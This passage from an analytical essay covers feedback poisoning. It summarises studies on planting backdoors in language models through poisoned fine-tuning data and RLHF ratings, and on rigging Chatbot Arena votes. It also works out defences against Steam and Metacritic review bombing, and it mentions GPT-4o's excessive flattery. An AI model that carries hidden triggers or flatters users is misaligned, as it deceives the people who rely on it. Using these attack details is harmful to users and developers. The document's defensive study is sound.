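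Clean data can help an attacker plant a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples, which sometimes failed to plant one. The same examples worked reliably once the researchers mixed in clean examples with the same task and format. Poisoned examples alone don't show whether the bad behaviour goes with the trigger or with the task. The clean examples show the same task with neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, so the model can link the behaviour to the trigger. Someone who inspects examples one at a time can therefore underestimate what a model will learn from the whole set.

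Slower learning made the attack harder in Souly and colleagues' experiments, though less than one might expect. The learning rate controls how much each example changes the model. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with the learning rate cut to a sixteenth of its original value, the attacker needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20 to reach 80% success.

Clean data weakened the attack more when it came after the poisoned examples than a large stock of earlier data did. When the poisoned examples all came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. Examples that directly contradicted the bad behaviour worked much faster. For the models that switched to German after a trigger, adding about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. Recent training can override earlier training, so in this respect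 a model behaves more like an exponential average than a lifetime average. This helps a developer who knows what to correct, but it would also help an attacker whose ratings arrive in the latest batch.

These results seem to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's view that the hostile share matters more than the number, but the two studies tested different things. Souly and colleagues changed the amount of clean data and trained the model to imitate the poisoned examples directly. Rando and Tramèr compared different hostile shares of a fixed-size dataset and used full RLHF, in which the attack had to survive a second stage. Neither study kept the number of hostile ratings fixed in full RLHF while adding more honest ones, the test a chatbot developer would most want to see. Hillel and colleagues came closest, but they used KTO and no more than 10,000 honest ratings.

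Anthropic also warned that the number might not stay constant for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than producing gibberish. It noted that an attacker's main difficulty is usually getting material into the training data. This is easier with user ratings, since the developer asks the public for them.

### Rigging a leaderboard

Votes can also change which models people choose. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses all past votes to give each model a score, with essentially the same formula as a reward model. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other.

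The models' anonymity is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite, but it is easy to get around. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a simple program could tell whether an answer came from a given model with more than 95% accuracy, mainly from the words in the answer. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the ranking with about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the pair, so most conversations produced no vote.

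| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A few hundred votes among 1.7 million can change the ranking because neighbouring models have nearly equal scores. Models with many votes were often harder to move, so a long voting record still offers some protection. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and took only about 30% as many hostile votes to move as those near the top. A newly released model is also an easier target because the site may show it more often, so the attacker wastes fewer conversations on other models.

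Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker who can identify every model can use nearly every conversation to promote a target model, including those in which the target doesn't appear. If the model just above the target loses to a third model, its score falls and the target may overtake it. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, attackers who voted only on the target raised it by about four places on average, and those who voted on everything raised it by about ten. Adding 100,000 votes from honest users at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. A more realistic test, with 25 models whose names the attacker had to guess, produced average gains of three to five places.

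Defences worked best when they made each conversation expensive for the attacker. Huang and colleagues estimated that without any protection an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it to build the program that recognises the target. If the site discounted votes on previously used prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20, and moving a model from fifth to first place would cost about $450,000. Logins, limits on votes per account and tests to exclude bots also raise the cost, and honest users lose little beyond some convenience and anonymity. However, a company that had secretly watermarked its own model's answers would avoid most of the $2.20, because it could recognise them whatever the prompt.

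Defences that look for suspicious votes were easier to evade. A statistical test could catch attackers who voted at random when the target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. Huang and colleagues proposed publishing slightly altered scores so that anyone who voted according to them would stand out, though this also makes the published ranking less accurate. Min and colleagues found that attackers who cast about a fifth of their votes normally could reduce the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of their gain.

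Min and colleagues also tested a filter that discards unlikely results. At the strictest setting, if past votes gave one model more than a 70% chance of winning, the site ignored any vote for its opponent. Attackers still gained six or seven places instead of about ten. If 25% of people preferred the weaker model in such a pair, the site would discard all their votes and record the stronger model as unbeaten. A model that had really improved could never gain from beating a much higher-rated one, so the filter would hinder honest changes to the ranking about as much as it hindered attacks.

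These were all simulations. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its real ranking. It was already using bot protection and limits on voting, and it added more defences while working with Huang and colleagues.

### Attacks on working systems

Attacks on simpler learners have a longer history. In the early 2000s, researchers showed that fake profiles could manipulate recommender systems, which suggest items that people with similar tastes have liked. The fake accounts rate popular items much as ordinary users do, so the system matches them with many real people, and then they all give the target item the highest rating. Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter in a similar way. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, reported at least four large-scale attempts within a few months, in which spammers had reported huge numbers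 of their own messages as not spam.

The Gmail reports are good evidence that organised groups will attack a learner through its feedback buttons when they can profit from it. The evidence for language models is still experimental. Hillel and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr, and Souly and colleagues poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves, and none of them documents an attacker changing a public chatbot through ratings. GPT-4o did change while in public use, but because of honest ratings and OpenAI's own decisions. Tay faced a real attack, but nobody has established that the chatbot learned from it.

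A successful attack on a chatbot might also be hard to recognise. Hostile reviews of a game are public, but only the developer can see who rated a chatbot's answers. A planted falsehood looks much like an ordinary chatbot mistake, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. Finding harmful prompts among the ratings would not prove an attack. Rando and Tramèr point out that developers collect such prompts on purpose, to teach their models to refuse them.

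## How much inertia each episode needed, and what it would have cost

For most of these episodes, the published numbers are enough to estimate how much inertia would have protected the learner. Protection here means that coordinated feedback shifts the score by at most 5 points on a 100-point scale, which many shoppers would overlook. The counterfactual scores below are new estimates, not figures from the platforms or the studies. They assume that honest people would have posted the same ratings at the same times under a slower rule, and that nobody copied the displayed score. Copying would make each shift last longer.

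### Tay and the length of a delay

No memory length would have stopped Tay's "repeat after me" command, so slower learning matters only for whatever else Tay may have picked up from users. We can't calculate a suitable half-life for that because nobody has published the hostile share of Tay's input, but we can work out a suitable delay from the times alone. If Microsoft had held every conversation for 24 hours before it could affect replies to other people, nothing that users wrote on launch day could have changed what other users saw, because Tay was online for about 16 hours. Even a 13-hour delay would probably have covered the messages from 4chan, where the first thread about Tay began at 11:00, according to Exploring Possibility Space. With a 24-hour delay, Tay would have picked up new jokes a day later, which is a very small loss.

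Suppose an operator takes R days to notice an attack and stop it, and the learner waits d days before using any feedback. If d is at least R, the operator can delete the hostile feedback before any of it counts. If d is shorter, the output is wrong for R − d days instead of R. When the error grows steadily until the operator acts, the total distortion is proportional to (R − d)², so a delay of half the reaction time prevents three quarters of it. The delay also makes every real change show up d days late.

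Delaying feedback by d days helps only if somebody inspects it during the delay. If staff notice an attack only when the output goes wrong, the delay just postpones the same damage. The tweets that users dictated to Tay would have alerted Microsoft on the first day anyway, but few attacks are so obvious.

On Steam, a score can fall faster than staff react. Notebookcheck reported that the brawling game *Party Animals* went from "Very Positive" to "Mostly Negative" in under 24 hours after its studio announced a $75,000 contest for AI-generated videos. In the *Dead by Daylight* case, Valve excluded the reviews of 1 to 6 November, and the game's label had recovered by 9 November. If Valve had waited nine days before counting each review, and staff had worked at the same speed, none of the excluded reviews would have affected the score.

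### A typical episode on Steam

For two fifths of the games that Ribeiro studied, the review-bombing episode supplied less than 1% of all reviews. Ribeiro's figures are roughly consistent with negative reviews rising from 15% in ordinary times to 55% during an episode. If the episode supplied exactly 1% of a game's reviews, that rise would lower its lifetime score by 1% of 40 points, or 0.4 of a point, so the score would need no further protection.

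The same game's 30-day score can drop sharply. Suppose the game has 220,000 lifetime reviews and normally gets 1,000 a month. If the episode brings 2,200 reviews in ten days, about the average for Ribeiro's episodes excluding *War Thunder*, the recent score falls from 85% to 54%.

To limit that fall to 5 points, Steam would have to extend the window from 30 days to about 470. With that window, the score would take nearly eight months to move halfway to its new level after a real change in quality.

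The operator can get the same protection with much less delay by giving each day equal weight, regardless of how many reviews arrive that day. Ten days that are each 40 points too low reduce an 80-day average by 5 points, so an 80-day window is enough. Half of a real change then shows up after 40 days. The median of the last 30 daily scores would hardly move during the episode and would register a real change after 16 days.

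Longer campaigns require more inertia, and most of the periods that Valve marked lasted between 10 and 100 days. For a campaign of T days with the same 40-point drop, an equal-weight mean needs a window of 8T days and takes 4T days to show half of a real change. A median needs a window just over 2T days long and shows a real change after slightly more than T days. For a 40-day campaign, the wait is 160 days with the mean and 41 with the median.

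The median is clearly the better choice for this game, which gets 33 reviews a day, but it would work poorly for a game that gets two. If 85% of players like such a game, both reviews will be positive on most days, so the median daily score will be 100%. The operator would have to group the reviews by week instead, which would make the score react more slowly.

*War Thunder* falls between the typical case and the worst ones. Its episode brought in close to 100,000 reviews, about an eighth of the game's total of more than 800,000. If 85% of the game's other reviews were positive and 57% of the episode's reviews were negative (the average for all Ribeiro's episodes), the episode lowered the lifetime score by about 5 points. If all of the episode's reviews were negative instead, the drop was about 11 points. So even a lifetime average based on several hundred thousand reviews may miss the 5-point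 target.

### Games with too little history

*Feed the Cups* had far fewer other reviews to offset the episode's 7,752, which made up nearly 60% of its total. If 57% of those 7,752 were negative, as in the episodes combined, and 85% of the game's other reviews were positive, its lifetime score would end up at about 60%. If 90% were negative instead, it would end up at about 40%, on the edge of the range where Steam's algorithms count a score against a game. The score would have been lower still during the episode if some of the favourable reviews came afterwards.

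An operator can make a game's score harder to move by adding imaginary votes at an ordinary score. To keep *Feed the Cups* within 5 points of 85%, Steam would have needed between 53,000 and 103,000 imaginary votes. The game had only about 5,200 real reviews from outside the episode, so its score would have reflected almost nothing but the imaginary votes. Since the episode lasted about a month, an update threshold of 31 days might have blocked it, but customers would have waited a month to learn of any real change.

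Valve instead excluded the reviews from the score, and had done so by 26 May 2024. That day, in *Request for Action on "Feed the Cups" Developer Misconduct*, Mika OwO (2024) complained on Steam's forum that the exclusion hid genuine concerns about the developers' remarks on female players. Another user replied that he and his wife liked this type of game but wouldn't buy this one because of the condescension. His reply shows that a complaint Valve considers off-topic can change whether someone buys the game, though one forum post isn't evidence about customers in general.

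*The Last of Us Part II* had no history at all when the attack began. Suppose Metacritic had given every new game imaginary votes at 7, which Cantone and colleagues treat as a typical user score. Their data contain 65,466 written reviews, and the game's score settled at 5.7. If those reviews had been the only ratings, Metacritic would have needed about 105,000 imaginary votes to hold the score at 6.5:

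(65,466 × 5.7 + 105,000 × 7) / (65,466 + 105,000) ≈ 6.5

The true requirement was higher, because the score also includes ratings without text. When the game had 100,000 ratings in all, its score was 4.9, and holding it at 6.5 would have taken 320,000 imaginary votes.

Even 105,000 imaginary votes would have made the site useless for other games, because a game with 1,000 real ratings would show 7.0 whether those ratings averaged 9 or 3. A site can sensibly add a few dozen imaginary votes so that the first three raters don't determine a new game's score, but not enough to withstand a crowd of this size.

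A waiting period would have discarded less information. The worst of the attack lasted four to six days, and the first 50,000 ratings averaged 3.9. If ratings without text arrived at the same pace as written reviews, those 50,000 came in over about four days. Excluding them would have raised the score at 125,000 ratings from 5.5 to about 6.6.

That estimate is optimistic because some people who had to wait might have come back to post a zero, and fewer defenders might have turned up without a low score to provoke them.

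### Chatbots trained on ratings

Collecting ratings for longer between updates would dilute a short attack on a chatbot. But at GPT-4o's interval of about ten weeks, attackers who doubled the number of ratings for one weekend would still have supplied just under 3% of a batch. Rando and Tramèr's single-topic backdoor worked with about that share, and Hillel and colleagues influenced a small model with 1%.

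To get the weekend's share below 1%, the developer would have to collect ratings for about 200 days. A user's complaint would then wait more than three months on average before the next round of training, compared with five weeks now. Even 1% might be too much on a narrow subject. If only 1,000 of a batch's million ratings concern a particular politician, adding 1,000 hostile ones would make up half of the ratings on that politician but only about 0.1% of the batch.

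A longer interval might help even less against hidden triggers, because extra clean data barely weakened the attack in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Those experiments didn't involve user ratings, though.

The same rule applies to release checks, which also act as a delay. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's excessive flattery within about three days of releasing the update, which suggests that an extra week of testing could have been long enough if it had included a test for flattery, which OpenAI lacked. Without such a test, OpenAI might have released the same model a week later. The extra week would have lengthened the interval between updates by a tenth.

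### What the same inertia does to real changes

Sometimes a sudden fall in a score is deserved. An update and a new Steam version of the dress-up game *Infinity Nikki* were so faulty that the developer apologised for "nearly one hundred issues", according to GamesRadar+'s *In the longest dev apology in years, Infinity Nikki dev owns up*. A six-day waiting period, long enough to outlast the worst of the attack on *The Last of Us Part II*, would have left the first week's players to discover the faults for themselves. With 105,000 imaginary votes, the score would hardly have reflected the faults.

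A gradual decline also barely shows in a lifetime average. GameLuster's *Helldivers 2 Review Score Slips to Mostly Negative as Backlash Escalates* (2026) reported that the game's 30-day score had fallen to 37%, from 52% in April 2026, after months of complaints about paid extras and balance changes. The 30-day score came from just over 10,000 reviews. The game already had almost 470,000 reviews in May 2024, so a month at 37% would have lowered a lifetime score of 70% by less than a point.

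The same average rises slowly after a developer repairs a game. *No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game, was rated "Overwhelmingly Negative" on Steam shortly after its launch in 2016. Engadget's *No Man's Sky finally has a 'very positive' rating on Steam* (2024) reported that its lifetime score reached 80% only in November 2024, with nearly 246,000 reviews. By then 96% of recent reviews were positive, according to Gamereactor's *More than eight years after launch, No Man's Sky's redemption arc* (2024).

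If new reviews stay at 96%, the lifetime score will need another 410,000 of them to reach 90%. At the average pace of the first eight years, that would take about 14 years. An exponential average with a half-life of 109 days, slow enough to withstand the ten-day attack calculated earlier, would cover nine tenths of the distance to 96% within a year. (The studio improved the game gradually, so no single date marks the repair.)

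The *Helldivers 2* protest of May 2024 is the strongest case against slow scores, because the complaint succeeded. Its numbers can also be used to check the method. Before the protest, 83% of all reviews and 80% of recent ones were positive, according to MeinMMO's *Helldivers 2 receives thousands of negative reviews on Steam* (2024). Players then posted over 62,000 negative reviews on 3 May and another 81,000 on 4 May, according to VideoGamer's *Helldivers 2 reviews reach ‘Mostly Negative’ score following PSN controversy*.

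GamesRadar counted 144,000 negative reviews in those two days, out of 190,000 reviews in the past 30 days and almost 470,000 in total. If the remaining reviews were as favourable as before, the recent score would have been 19% and the lifetime score 58%. The recent score matches the low of around 19% that VideoGamer later reported, and the lifetime score matches the "Mixed" label for all reviews.

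The next table estimates what shoppers would have seen after those two days under other rules. For the rules based on daily scores, it assumes that the score started at 80% and that 10% of each day's reviews were positive, the share MeinMMO found early on 3 May.

| Rule | Score after two days of protest | Time for half of a lasting change to appear |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews from the past 30 days | 19% | 15 days |
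| All reviews ever posted | 58% | As long as the game has been on sale |
| 30 days, each with equal weight | 75% | 15 days |
| 80 days, each with equal weight | 78% | 40 days |
| Exponential average, 109-day half-life | 79% | 109 days |
| Median of 30 daily scores | About 80% | 16 days, then nearly all at once |
| 11-day update threshold | 80% | 11 days, then all at once |

(The times in the last column assume a steady flow of reviews. In a flood like this one, the first two rules react much faster.)

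Any rule that would have contained an ordinary review bomb would also have nearly hidden this protest. The studio's chief executive, Johan Pilestedt, had publicly called the backlash warranted, and Sony withdrew its account requirement on 6 May. An 11-day threshold would have left the score unchanged until the middle of the month. If the protest had continued that long, shoppers would still have seen the drop before the requirement took effect on 30 May, but the drop would have come too late to help the studio in its talks with Sony that weekend.

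A slower score wouldn't have silenced the players completely, because journalists also reported the number of negative reviews, which no averaging rule changes. But some players have few other ways to be heard. When players criticised changes to the card game *Slay the Spire 2* in 2026, most of the negative reviews were in Simplified Chinese. Yano, a co-founder of the game's studio, partly blamed the reviews' harsh tone on restrictions on online activity in some regions, according to PC Gamer's *Mega Crit co-founder says he wasn't bothered by the Steam backlash*. He understood why people who struggled to feel heard would try to affect the game's visibility in the shop.

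### Attackers who slow down or come back

The calculations so far assume that attackers behave the same way under a slower rule, but attackers who know the rule can adapt. The typical Steam episode contained about 1,160 more negative reviews than ten ordinary days would have brought. Under the rule that weights each of 80 days equally, those 1,160 reviewers could lower the score by about 8 points if they all posted within ten days and nobody posted positive reviews to defend the game.

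If they posted 33 reviews a day instead, they would write half of all reviews for 35 days and lower the score by about 19 points. They would also be less conspicuous, because daily reviews would double instead of more than quadrupling. Spreading the reviews out would not lower a lifetime average of individual reviews any further, because every review counts the same whenever it arrives.

Spreading reviews over five weeks would be harder for an angry crowd, whose volunteers would have to wait their turn, than for a company with a list of paid reviewers. Equal daily weights therefore protect better against spontaneous protests than against professional manipulation, although the protests are more likely to contain useful information.

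Patient attackers can also defeat a delay by working so gradually that the operator doesn't react until the delay has passed. Tay's attackers posted their instructions and showed off their results in public, but someone who plants a false statement in a chatbot through a few ratings a day may never attract attention, in which case no delay is long enough.

Repeated attacks are a particular problem for scores with long memory. With a half-life of 109 days, the ten-day attack calculated earlier lowers the score by 5 points, and the effect fades slowly. If attackers return every 90 days, each attack adds to what is left of the previous ones, and the score eventually stays between about 7 and 11 points too low. With a half-life of seven days, each attack would lower the score by 51 points, but the score would be within 5 points of normal on about 57 of every 90 days.

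Ribeiro found that the same crowd seldom returns, but a game can still draw different complaints in succession. *Slay the Spire 2* fell from "Overwhelmingly Positive" to "Mixed" after players objected to two or more updates, and then to "Mostly Negative" after a review bomb, according to *Steam Best-Selling Game Review Bombed by PC Gamers* (2026). Excluding the whole period would also have discarded the complaints about the updates.

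### The same protection by other means

Ownership checks don't slow a score's response to real changes among customers. They would have excluded anyone who attacked *The Last of Us Part II* without buying it, but nobody knows how many did. Steam had these checks in place during the episodes Ribeiro studied, so those results already include any protection the checks give.

Purchase requirements are also cheaper to get around than they look. Mahler, the developer of *No Rest for the Wicked*, complained in a statement quoted by MP1st that someone can buy a game, post a negative review and immediately get a refund, and the review still counts. Steam could exclude reviews from refunded purchases, but people often return a game because it doesn't work, and their reviews are some of the most useful.

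Requiring reviewers to have a track record would have slightly lowered the score of *The Last of Us Part II*. Cantone and colleagues found that people who had reviewed something else on Metacritic gave it 4.6 on average, compared with 5.2 from those who hadn't. The requirement would have excluded most of the one-time reviewers and lowered the average for English reviews from 5.0 to 4.6.

Human review can provide the same protection as long memory with much less delay. In the typical episode, holding reviews for nine days and excluding the campaign during that time would have kept the displacement at zero. A real change would have appeared nine days late, compared with 16 days late under the median. Under the 80-day average, half of the change would have taken 40 days to appear. The operator would also have lost about 330 ordinary reviews.

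Valve could hold reviews only when its software detects a surge, so most games would have no delay. But a broken update would usually trigger the hold too, and shoppers would lose nine days of warnings when they most needed them. This approach also depends on the staff's judgement, because Ribeiro's program was too unreliable to replace them.

Community Notes requires support from people who usually disagree with each other. A similar rule might distinguish the *Helldivers 2* protest from the fight over *The Last of Us Part II*. Early on 3 May, 90% of the day's reviewers of *Helldivers 2* were negative, and there was no large opposing camp. On Metacritic, almost as many English reviews gave *The Last of Us Part II* a 10 as gave it a 0 or 1. The rule would probably have let the *Helldivers 2* complaint through and discounted many of the reviews on both sides of the fight over *The Last of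 Us Part II*.

However, such a rule requires identifying people who usually disagree, which is possible only from their other ratings. Most of the game's reviewers on Metacritic had no other ratings. Steam has more data, but the median participant in Ribeiro's episodes had reviewed only five games, and five thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes reveal little about someone's point of view. The *Helldivers 2* figure also leaves out players who didn't mind the account requirement and so had no reason to post a review that day.

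Cantone and colleagues suggest two other ways to collect the missing information. A site could let people rate a game before its release and again afterwards, and keep both ratings. This would separate expectations from experience, give a new game something like a history, and make a rush of new accounts before release easier to recognise as suspicious. The site could also assign reviews to a tribunal of experienced users, whose verdicts would determine how much weight each review gets. Because jurors couldn't choose their cases, a group would find it harder to flood a single game. They didn't test either proposal, and a tribunal would need a great many jurors to get through 65,000 reviews in a few weeks.

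The table below gives the estimates for each episode. "Delay" is how long a real change would take to show up under the same rule.

| Episode | Inertia needed | Delay imposed on real change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, dictated tweets | No amount would work | None | Remove the command or check outgoing text |
| Tay, anything it learned | One-day delay | One day | Worth it, if staff inspect the conversations |
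| Typical Steam episode, lifetime score | No more than it already has | Half appears after as long again as the game has been on sale | Safe from the attack, but very slow to reflect repairs and decline |
| Typical Steam episode, recent score | 80 days with equal weight, or a 30-day median | 40 days for half, or 16 days for nearly all | The median is better for games with many reviews |
| *Feed the Cups* | 31-day threshold, or at least 53,000 imaginary votes | A month, or practically for ever | Human review costs less |
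| *The Last of Us Part II* | Wait of four to six days, or at least 105,000 imaginary votes | Four to six days, or practically for ever | A wait helps only if the attackers lose interest |
| Chatbot ratings, one weekend's surge | About 200 days between updates | Over three months on average | Better tests and a quick return to the old version |
| *Helldivers 2*, 2024 | An 11-day threshold would have hidden the protest | 11 days | Inertia would have muted a justified complaint |
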